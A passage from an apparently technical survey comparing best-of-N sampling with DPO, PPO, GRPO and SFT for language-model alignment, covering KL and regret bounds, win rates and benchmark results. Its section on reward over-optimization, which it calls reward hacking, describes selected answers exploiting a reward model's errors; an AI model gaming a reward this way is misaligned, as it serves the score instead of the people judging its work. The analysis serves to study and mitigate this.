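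The KL formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice among its N samples. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats. Most paragraph-length replies should meet this condition, but one-word answers and stock refusals do not. For these cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses the reference probability of the selected answer. Many papers have used the simple formula to plot reward against KL. Any error from the formula makes best-of-N look further from the reference model than it is, which disadvantages it in comparisons with trained models.

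A similar result holds for average reward, the quantity that RLHF maximizes. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) shows that any method that stays within a KL limit and gets nearly the maximum average reward must produce nearly the same distribution as ideal RLHF. It also proves that best-of-N gets nearly the maximum as answers become long, if N is about e raised to the KL limit. This second proof assumes that the model draws every token independently and that the reward is a sum of scores for single tokens. Real language models satisfy neither condition, and the authors present them as simplifications.

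Best-of-N becomes impractical for long answers because, at a fixed shift per token, the required N grows exponentially with length. A shift of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 4 nats over 200 tokens, which takes about 55 samples. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 20 nats, which takes nearly 500 million. A trained model can move 20 nats from the reference and still write only one answer per prompt. According to Beirami and colleagues, choosing the best continuation block by block generally reaches similar trade-offs to best-of-N with about a tenth as many samples.

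The second assumption, that the judge and the reward model agree, fails in nearly every real comparison, because a reward model selects the answers while a person or a stronger language model decides which answer wins.

### How more samples can make answers worse

Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference model's answers is worthless, but the reward model scores it higher than any good answer. Suppose also that the reward model ranks all other answers correctly. Best-of-N then returns a worthless answer whenever the samples include one.

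| N | Win rate by the reward model's scores | Chance of a worthless answer | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.6% | 93% |
| 31 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 94% |
| 128 | 99.2% | 12% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 63% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 99.98% | 99% | under 1% |

The true win rate peaks near N = 31 and then collapses, while the reward model's scores keep rising steadily. This is reward over-optimization, often called reward hacking. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) makes the general point that best-of-N can reach a win rate of N/(N+1) as measured by the reward model while its true reward falls further and further behind.

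Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how large this effect can be. They measure the reward model's error by ε², its average squared difference from the true reward on the reference model's answers. They measure success by regret, the amount by which the average true reward falls short of that of some better policy π*. How hard π* is to match depends on coverage, defined as

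$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A low C means the reference model already has a reasonable chance of writing the answers π* would give. If π* picks at random from the best 1% of the reference model's answers, C is 100.

No method can escape the reward model's errors entirely. Whatever rule one uses to choose among samples, Huang and colleagues can construct a case in which the regret is at least ¼√(Cε²). With C = 100 and ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is an eighth of the scale. For best-of-N they prove that, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor,

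$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the damage from answers that the reward model overrates. It grows with N because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was under the reference model, and large errors can go undetected among answers that the reference model rarely writes. The benefit of extra samples also levels off. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true rewards follow a normal distribution, no selection rule can raise the average true reward by more than √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which is 2.4 for N = 16 and 3.7 for N = 1,000.

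Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N's regret scales with ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, while the lower limit for all methods scales with ε. Reducing the error a thousandfold would lower the limit a thousandfold but best-of-N's regret only a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues attribute this gap to N controlling both how widely best-of-N searches and how much it relies on the reward model.

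Best-of-N does reach the limit, up to a logarithmic factor, under a stricter condition called uniform coverage, which requires the largest ratio of π* to the reference model to be small, not just the average ratio C. The two can differ greatly. Suppose π* copies the reference model 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives one excellent answer that the reference model writes once in a million tries. Then C is only about 2, but the largest ratio is about 1,000.

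Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It draws N samples and gives each the weight

$$w(y)=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and λ is the value that makes the weights average 1. It then picks a sample with probability proportional to its weight. With four samples scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and β = 0.2, λ is 0.33, and the probabilities are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. Best-of-4 would return the last one every time. The weight limits how much more likely any answer can become to roughly the reward range divided by β, however many samples the method draws. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 10. The exponential weight in RLHF's tilted distribution can reach e¹⁰, about 22,000. Huang and colleagues prove that their method matches the lower limit apart from a constant factor, and that the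 guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

Trained models can also over-optimize. Earlier work by the same group showed that the tilted distribution can miss the optimal rate whatever the value of β, and that a training method with the same kind of linear weight achieves that rate. Over-optimization comes from following an imperfect reward too strongly, whether in training or at inference.

Huang and colleagues ran their experiments with N = 8,192 on questions with a single correct answer. With the small model Phi-3-Mini and a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N lowered accuracy on grade-school math by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and their method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, which they suspect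 is because the answers were either right or wrong. In that case, the best policy picks uniformly among correct answers, so average and uniform coverage are the same and best-of-N should already be close to optimal.

### Win rate or average reward

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N than the earlier paper. It measures success by the true win rate against the reference model instead of the average true reward. It also replaces squared error as the measure of the reward model's error with ε_pw, the fraction of pairs of reference-model answers that the reward model orders wrongly. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not ε_pw or the answer that best-of-N selects.

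Their bound for best-of-N again has two opposing terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$\text{win-rate regret}\;\lesssim\;N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\mathcal{E}_N(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the part of π*'s probability that exceeds N times the reference model's. If π* picks from the best 1% of answers, this term is zero when N is at least 100. Sriraman and Block prove that no method that samples from the reference model and scores the results can guarantee a trade-off between these terms that is better by more than a logarithmic factor. Best-of-N is therefore optimal for win rate when N is tuned correctly.

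The two papers agree that too large an N causes harm. They disagree about whether a tuned best-of-N is good enough, because average reward depends on how much better an answer is, while win rate depends only on whether it is better. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is brilliant, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are worth about 0.1. A policy that picks at random from the best 1% has an average reward of 0.19 and a win rate of 99.5%. One that always gives a brilliant answer has an average reward of 1, but its win rate is only slightly higher, at 99.95%. Best-of-N needs thousands of samples to get that extra reward, which also exposes it to rare overrated answers. It needs far fewer samples for a high win rate. Sriraman and Block say that the earlier proof of suboptimality relies on cases like this, in which rare answers have a large effect on average reward but almost none on win rate.

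*Preference learning made easy* argues that an evaluation based on preference data alone must meet two requirements. Its score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the answer, and it must weight prompts, answers and opponents by how often they occur. Only win rates meet both requirements, including those that apply an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging. If people's judgments follow the Bradley-Terry formula, average reward is one of these win rates, with log(*p*/(1−*p*)) as the function. On that scale, an increase from 99% to 99.9% counts about as much as one from 50% to 91%, whereas in an ordinary win rate it counts for less than one percentage point.

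We therefore cannot tell from preference data which objective is right. The ordinary win rate is the natural choice for a chat assistant judged by comparisons, as Sriraman and Block argue. Average reward seems closer to what matters to someone who wants one exceptional proof or design. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two objectives coincide.

Sriraman and Block also offer a variant of best-of-N that doesn't get worse as N grows. It draws N samples, keeps the N/M with the highest scores, and returns one of them at random. In the worthless-answers example, M = 31 gives a 3% chance of returning a worthless answer and a true win rate of about 95%, however large N becomes. Extra samples only locate the cutoff more precisely. The variant limits the harm from the reward model's errors but doesn't correct them, and M still needs tuning. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to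 remain the usual choice where this protection isn't needed. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can have a far lower win rate than their variant, since it gives extra weight to score differences that don't affect which answer wins.

Both sets of guarantees describe worst cases and are weak for realistic reward models. One reward model in *Preference learning made easy* matched the judge's preference on 82.8% of pairs, an error rate of about 17%. At that error rate, the first term of Sriraman and Block's bound exceeds 1 at N = 4, including the logarithm but ignoring constants. A win rate cannot fall by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for N ≥ 4, although best-of-N may still work well in practice.

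The error term also depends on the opponent. When the opponent is not the reference model, Sriraman and Block multiply this term by the largest ratio between the opponent's probability for an answer and the reference model's. If a stronger model finds each token of a 200-token answer 10% more likely than the reference model does, the ratio for that answer is about 190 million. Their theorem therefore guarantees little about win rates against a model like GPT-4.

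### Why DPO and SFT do not optimize win rate

A method fully optimizes win rate if every improvement in its training objective also improves the win rate and the objective's best solution has the highest possible win rate. RLHF without its KL penalty has both properties when the Bradley-Terry formula holds and the reward model is accurate. With the penalty, an improvement in the objective means a higher win rate or a smaller distance from the reference model. *Preference learning made easy* shows that DPO lacks the first property and that SFT on preferred answers lacks both.

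DPO's ideal solution is the same as RLHF's, so the problem lies in how training approaches it. The loss weights each pair by how often it appears in the dataset, not by how often the model would write those answers. The loss can therefore fall while likelihood displacement moves probability to answers outside the dataset that the judge would like less. Even if the model generates fresh pairs throughout training, a lower DPO loss can come with a lower win rate, because the loss measures how accurately the model predicts the judge's preferences rather than how often it writes answers the judge prefers.

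SFT on preferred answers has a lower ceiling. When the model itself wrote both answers in each pair, perfect training leads to a win rate over the original model of

$$\tfrac12+2\,\text{Var}(q)$$

where q is an answer's chance of beating a random answer from the same model, and the variance is averaged over prompts. If the judge is perfectly consistent and there are no ties, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its variance is then 1/12 and the win rate is 66.7%, the same as for best-of-2. This is no coincidence, because a model that imitates the winners of pairs is imitating best-of-2 sampling. Noisy judgments reduce the variance. If q has a standard deviation of 0.2, the win rate is only 58%, and if all the model's answers are equally good, SFT gains nothing. A stricter filter raises the ceiling, so perfect training on the best of 16 samples would give 94.1%.

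These results rank the methods by what they could achieve in theory. In tests with the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, RLHF fell well short of its theoretical win rate, while SFT came close to its own. Replacing the learned reward model with the judge didn't help RLHF, which suggests that the shortfall came from difficulties in optimization. Across many variants of RLHF, the final training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective or the strength of the KL penalty did. The paper concludes that RLHF has the highest theoretical potential, followed by DPO and then SFT, but that the order is reversed for ease of training. With best-of-N, optimization difficulties can arise only in training the reward model.

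Developers who use DPO should choose among saved versions of the model by measuring win rates, because validation loss can be misleading. This also helps explain why stopping DPO after one pass through the data often works well, even without signs of overfitting. Reinforcement learning should be run several times with different random seeds, since a run can fail for reasons unrelated to its objective. For SFT, the paper recommends collecting more varied answers before asking for judgments, so that the preferred answers are further above average.

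## Experiments comparing supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning

When an inference-time method beats DPO, it has been compared with one particular DPO run, so it matters how well such runs usually perform. On chat, DPO clearly improves on SFT and comes close to PPO, but DPO trained on a fixed dataset does much worse than DPO trained on answers generated during training. Results on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, vary much more and depend heavily on who wrote the training answers.

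### The 2023 DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2-large continued the openings of movie reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to label the more positive continuations as preferred, so they knew the true reward. They made 22 training runs with several methods and settings, including four values of β for DPO and four KL targets for PPO, and measured average reward and KL divergence after every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL. It even beat a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores instead of on a learned reward model.

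DPO and PPO have the same optimum, the tilted distribution. PPO with the true reward did not need to learn about preferences, so its lower curve means it failed to find that optimum. The experiment is good evidence that DPO is easier to optimize, at least with a small model and noise-free labels.

The second task was to summarize Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. PPO was more sensitive to temperature, and at high temperatures its summaries could be as poor as those of the original GPT-J. Further SFT on the preferred summaries hardly improved on the SFT model, which fits the theoretical result that imitating the preferred response in each pair can bring only small gains.

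The same DPO and PPO models then summarized news articles, which were new to both. DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. At temperature 0.25, DPO won 31% and PPO won 23%.

For dialogue, the third task, Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model. They tried one that others had trained on the same data, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat an untuned base model less than half its size. They used the best of 128 samples as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. So the evidence for DPO over PPO came from one small synthetic task and one pair of summarization models, with no model larger than 6 billion parameters. However, they barely tuned DPO's β, and better tuning might have raised its scores.

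### PPO with more careful tuning

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why the most successful commercial assistants used PPO when DPO models often had the best results on academic benchmarks. They suspected that researchers could get better results from PPO, and found three changes that helped: rescaling the advantages (estimates of how much better an answer did than expected), using larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy during training. The last change loosens the KL penalty, so their PPO models could move further from the SFT model than the usual objective allows.

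They compared the methods using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's dialogue data, the dataset for which the 2023 paper had no working PPO model. In GPT-4's judgments, PPO's answer beat DPO's in 42% of comparisons, tied in 28% and lost in 30%, which gives PPO a win rate of 56% when ties count as half a win. Against the SFT model, PPO's win rate was 72.5% and DPO's was 68.5%. Tuning accounted for little of PPO's lead here. On a reward model used only for evaluation, DPO averaged 0.611, PPO with ordinary settings 0.706, and fully tuned PPO 0.718.

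The gap was much wider when answers had to be both safe and helpful. Xu and colleagues used a dataset labeled for both qualities and built preference pairs that put safety first. DPO did badly at first and improved as they changed its training data. The table gives helpfulness relative to a model that the dataset's creators released.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, from a general SFT model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
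| DPO, from the same model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after more SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| … and without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| … and without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO, four rounds on its own new answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |

DPO could match PPO's safety only by being less helpful. It was sensitive to pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe, similar to Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, in which most pairs contained two refusals.

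Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weaknesses to the difference between the dataset's answers and what the model would write. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer was absent from the data. PPO kept the probability of such answers low because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes.

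### The algorithm compared with the data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of algorithm matters compared with the preference data, the reward model and the prompts for PPO. They started from the 13-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 2 and varied these four factors one at a time. They scored each model on 11 benchmarks in six categories, such as coding, safety and instruction following, and averaged the category scores.

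| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| From SFT alone to DPO on the best dataset | 56.8 → 61.0 |
| From DPO to PPO on the same dataset | 61.0 → 62.2 |
| From a 13-billion- to a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| Adding math and code prompts | 62.8 → 62.4 |

The choice of data had the largest effect. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and some datasets made the SFT model worse. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare chatbots, gave the lowest average and cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best dataset was a version of UltraFeedback that rates each answer on several qualities separately and averages the ratings. Even with this dataset, DPO mainly improved truthfulness and instruction following. Factual knowledge scores stayed within about a point of the SFT model's on every dataset.

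Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on five datasets, giving both the same labeled pairs. PPO had the higher average on all five, by 0.7 points overall. It was 2.9 points ahead in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 behind in truthfulness. Its reported 2.3-point lead in safety comes nearly all from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO lowered the safety score by 12 points less than DPO did. On the other four datasets, the safety scores were within a point of each other. With the newer Llama 3 8B model, PPO scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1, although one sentence in the paper puts DPO ahead.

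A larger reward model did little for PPO except in grade-school math, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. It helped best-of-N sampling much more. Choosing the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, rather than taking a single answer, raised scores by 5.8 points with the small reward model and 10.3 points with the large one. These gains were measured only on benchmarks that require long answers, so they can't be compared directly with PPO's average. Still, they suggest that training captures only part of the benefit of a better reward model.

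PPO can also train on prompts that have no preference data. Ivison and colleagues used at most 20,000 prompts from the math benchmark's own training set with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and accuracy on that benchmark reached 62%, compared with 46% for SFT. A smaller reward model trained only on UltraFeedback did worse on such prompts than on the prompts in its training data.

### Over-optimization in DPO

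Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimization. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the first model's scores as they optimized against the second.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the 2023 paper reported a slight decline in performance late in dialogue training and raised the possibility that this was reward overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that such overoptimization is common. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with other loss functions, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the models four times during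 a single pass through the data and once at the end.

As the policy moved away from the reference model, the win rate first rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL constraint (low β) mostly peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined. The smallest model did worst, because it moved furthest from the reference model at any given β and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one, stayed closer to the reference model, and its win rate fell less.

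The win rates fit the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

The constants *a* and *b* are fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level when *d* is *e* times as large, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Leaving out the explicit reward model therefore doesn't remove the pattern.

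DPO's training statistics were of little use for predicting the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate. The probability of preferred answers was already falling while the win rate improved, so a drop in that probability was not in itself a bad sign.

Answer length accounts for some of this. DPO's implicit reward correlated more strongly with length in the weaker models, which may have learned the easiest feature of the preferred answers first. But adding a length penalty did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

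A DPO baseline's performance can therefore peak before the end of the first epoch and then decline. The GenARM comparison trained its DPO baseline for one full epoch.

Corrections to the loss have had modest results so far. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) reports length-controlled win rates, which adjust statistically for the judge's preference for longer answers. The reference model scored 4.9%, ordinary online DPO 6.6%, and a version with corrections for over-optimization, bad labels and wordiness 7.9%. Correcting only for over-optimization gave 6.2%, slightly below ordinary online DPO. These rates are all low and close together, so their order may not mean much.

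### Training on fresh answers

Most recent comparisons use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, so GRPO needs no critic. Suppose a right answer to a math problem gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If two of eight answers are right, the right answers have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

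Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested whether DPO works better when a more recent copy of the model writes the training answers. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they never updated this copy in offline DPO, updated it at every step in online DPO, and tried several intervals in between. For chat, they paired the answers to each prompt that a reward model scored highest and lowest. For math, they paired a right answer with a wrong one, using a program to check them.

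| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

The first two columns are chat benchmarks on which a language model judges the answers, and the third is accuracy on math problems. AlpacaEval's figure is a length-controlled win rate. The researchers trained separate models for chat and math.

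Training on answers sampled from the current model helped on every benchmark. The gain was largest on AlpacaEval, where online DPO scored 30 points higher than offline DPO. Updating the model that generates the answers every ten steps was enough for nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval, but not on Arena-Hard. Online DPO did better than GRPO on one of these two chat benchmarks and worse on the other, so the choice between their loss functions seems to matter much less than whether the answers come from the current model. Xu and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction on Anthropic's dialogue data, where PPO's win rate was 56% against DPO and 54% against iterated DPO.

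The chat scores probably exaggerate the improvement. Answers grew longer during training because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to correct for this when choosing a checkpoint. With GPT-4o as judge, their online DPO model scored 63% on AlpacaEval, compared with 44% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times its size, but on Arena-Hard it scored 50 and the larger model scored 56. Training on chat alone also lowered its Math500 accuracy from 47% to 35%. A model trained on both chat and math scored 57% on Math500 and 66% on AlpacaEval.

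The training answers may not need to be freshly generated. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) also found that online versions of DPO, GRPO and a related method won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as offline versions, again with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then closed the gap with offline data by making two changes to training. They regularly replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, and they stopped tokens from influencing training once their probability had moved too far from the reference model's. They derive both changes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities. The method works only if the starting model already assigns fairly high probability to the offline answers, which suggests that how closely the answers resemble the model's own matters more than when they were generated.

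### Mathematics and code

DPO's worst results come from programming. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama on two collections of contest problems, APPS and CodeContests, using test cases to check whether programs were correct. The APPS figures are for introductory problems, and a problem counts as solved if any of five programs works. For CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem, filters them with the public tests and submits ten.

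| Training | APPS, 7B | APPS, 13B | APPS, 34B | CodeContests, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.0% | 33.7% | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | not run | not run | not run | 0.0% |
| Iterated DPO | 20.9% | 33.0% | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 29.4% | 36.4% | 44.4% | 22.4% |

After one epoch, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. PPO did best with the two larger models but not with the smallest, contrary to the paper's claim that it surpasses other methods in all cases. PPO's results also depended on the three tuning changes that had hardly mattered for chat. With ordinary settings, PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. The score reached 44.4% only with all three changes.

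Despite these failures, DPO can work on tasks with checkable answers. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO in math. The training data may partly explain why DPO did worse in the programming experiments. For CodeContests, the DPO pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not the model's own. In the APPS experiment, the model wrote its own programs, but when all five of its attempts at a problem failed, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and contest programming is also harder than most of the math in these studies.

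Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a form of SFT in which researchers sample many answers, keep the correct ones and train on those. It amounts to imitating best-of-N with a perfect judge. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares it with GRPO, an RL method, on the same prompts. GRPO solved 77.8% of 300 test problems, 10.9 points more than the fine-tuned model, and its lead was 8 to 11 points across three sets of prompts. On two of these sets, both methods sampled the same number of answers, so GRPO's lead there does not come from seeing more of them. The researchers added those two comparisons after the main experiment. A likely reason for the lead is that GRPO also learns from wrong answers, which rejection sampling discards.

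Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared the methods in a single code base on Qwen 2.5 models and found that their ranking changed with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, the starting model solved 31.2% of grade-school math problems. Training raised this to 58.0% with a version of the reinforcement learning method GRPO, 54.4% with SFT and 49.1% with DPO. At 7 billion, the starting model solved 75.8%, and training raised this to only 76.4% with SFT, but to 83.9% with DPO and 85.8% with SimPO, a DPO variant that was the worst method at the smaller size. Li did not run reinforcement learning above 1.5 billion parameters.

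Li attributes the reversal to model size, but much of it may come from formatting. The scoring counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form. By Li's figures, more lenient scoring would add 3.9 points to the large SFT model's score and subtract 4.9 from SimPO's, leaving them at about 80% and 81%. On a harder set of math problems, all five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another. Training on grade-school problems seems to have taught these models to present answers in the expected form more than it taught them mathematics, which would also explain why the training made no difference on general benchmarks.

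Li also trained 20 variants of DPO with five random seeds each and found none significantly better than the original. This supports using plain DPO as a baseline, but the test could not rule out useful gains. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher on average but did not meet the strict significance threshold required for 19 simultaneous comparisons.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already writes from time to time, a limitation that DPO and SFT don't share. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares the three on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which had to answer from a supplied text even where it contradicted what they had learned in pretraining. From the same checkpoint, the reinforcement learning method GRPO improved the models a little, SFT moderately and DPO the most, almost to the maximum on questions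 like those in its training data. Before training, the models rarely gave the answer found in the text, so GRPO had little to reward, whereas the DPO pairs and SFT examples supplied that answer directly. This may be one reason to apply SFT first, then DPO, then GRPO, as in the recipe for the open model Olmo 3 7B that *WildTrace* (2026) follows.

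## Experiments comparing DPO with best-of-N sampling

Few experiments directly compare DPO with best-of-N sampling, though both can start from the same SFT model and preference pairs. The result depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-4 as judge, one answer from a DPO model was at least as good as the best of 128 from the SFT model. When the judge was the same reward model that picked the best-of-N answers, DPO came close to best-of-8 only by writing much longer answers.

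### One DPO answer against the best of 128

Rafailov and colleagues made the first of these comparisons with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 conversations that each end in two replies and a label for the preferred one. They had no existing SFT model for this data, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the preferred replies and started DPO training from the resulting model. For best-of-N, they trained a reward model on the same preference data and used it to pick among the fine-tuned model's samples. GPT-4 then compared each method's replies in single-exchange conversations with the dataset's preferred replies.

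When each method used its best temperature, DPO matched or beat best-of-128. DPO was also the only method that generates a single reply per prompt to improve on the dataset's preferred replies. A larger N would probably not have changed the result, because the gains from best-of-N had leveled off by 64 to 128 samples.

On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's highest win rate was higher than best-of-N's highest. DPO reached it at temperature 0, where best-of-N has no benefit because all N samples would be identical.

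DPO and best-of-128 used the same data, but best-of-128 generates 128 replies for every one it returns. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes best-of-N as a way to use more computation per answer, but says that comparing it with trained models is reasonable in some settings because researchers can measure the KL divergence of both. Best-of-128 has a KL divergence of at most 3.86 nats from the SFT model, while DPO has no fixed limit. Rafailov and colleagues measured KL only in their movie-review experiment, so on dialogue DPO may have matched best-of-128 by moving much further from the SFT model.

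Length may also have helped DPO. The GPT-4 prompt for judging summaries mentioned conciseness, but the prompt for dialogue mentioned only helpfulness. Two of the four DPO dialogue replies printed in the paper continued until they hit the length limit. GPT-4 preferred one of these, about the American civil rights movement, to a short clarifying question because it found the DPO reply more detailed, even though that reply called African Americans the dominant racial group of the time. GPT-4 did not always prefer the longer reply. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model correctly answered nine but then described a made-up "arithmetic-prefix method", and GPT-4 preferred the dataset's incorrect reply of "11".

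### When the reward model is also the judge

Gui and colleagues used one publicly available reward model to relabel the pairs in the datasets, rank the samples and decide which answers won, which removed any disagreement between selection and scoring. Their data were about 107,000 single-turn dialogues from the Anthropic dataset, with replies under 500 characters, and about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The starting model was again Pythia-2.8B after SFT on the preferred answers.

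For each prompt, they drew eight samples from this model. They used DPO to train models on the original pairs and, separately, on the best and worst of the eight samples, trying several values of β for each. They also trained a model with SFT on only the best samples. They then compared every model head-to-head with the starting model.

Because the selector and the judge are the same, best-of-8 should win 8 of 9 comparisons (89%), and it did, with little change in answer length. DPO on the original dialogue pairs reached about 85%, but only at values of β that made answers nearly twice as long. DPO did considerably better when trained on the model's own best and worst samples, which is consistent with other DPO experiments where fresh answers helped. SFT on the best samples improved only marginally on the starting model, although perfect training on that data would have produced the same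 89% as best-of-8.

The extra length probably comes from likelihood displacement. When Gui and colleagues trained with the DPO variant IPO, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers.

These results look less favorable to DPO than the 2023 comparison, at least partly because the experiments were designed differently. In 2023 the reward model only approximated GPT-4's preferences, so the reply it ranked first among 128 was often not the one GPT-4 would have chosen. In this experiment, best-of-N makes no selection errors. The experiment shows how closely each method can approach a known target without the errors that a real reward model would add.

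A change in length isn't necessarily bad either, because the starting model in this study was poor. Its reply to a request for a list of dirty words was "how about this?", and its reply to a question about whether the world is flat or round was that people most commonly view it as flat. A method that stays close to such a model keeps some of its faults. Gui and colleagues trained a model to imitate best-of-8, and its reply to the second question began by calling the world flat to a great extent, then added that measurements suggest a sphere.

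### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

That model came from their BoNBoN method. Researchers call this kind of training distillation, because it builds the effect of best-of-N into the weights. The BoNBoN loss has two parts, which for N = 8 are

$$L=-\alpha\log\pi(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{worst}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worst}}\mid x)}-18.15\right)^2$$

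The first part is ordinary SFT on the best sample, which prevents displacement. In the second part, 18.15 is the average gap between the two log-ratios under best-of-8 sampling. Gui and colleagues set α to 0.005, which made the two parts contribute about equally.

With one sample per prompt, the BoNBoN model beat the starting model about 85% of the time on dialogue, achieving nine-tenths of the gain that best-of-8 should deliver. Its answers lengthened far less than those of a DPO model with a similar win rate. BoNBoN draws its samples once and then trains offline, so Gui and colleagues suggest that the advantage of online over offline training may be artificial. They did not compare BoNBoN with an online method, so this remains a conjecture.

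*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, trains the policy to match the whole best-of-N distribution. Its loss combines two KL divergences. One penalizes the policy for rarely writing answers that best-of-N would often return, and the other for writing answers that best-of-N would seldom return. SFT on the best samples minimizes only the first.

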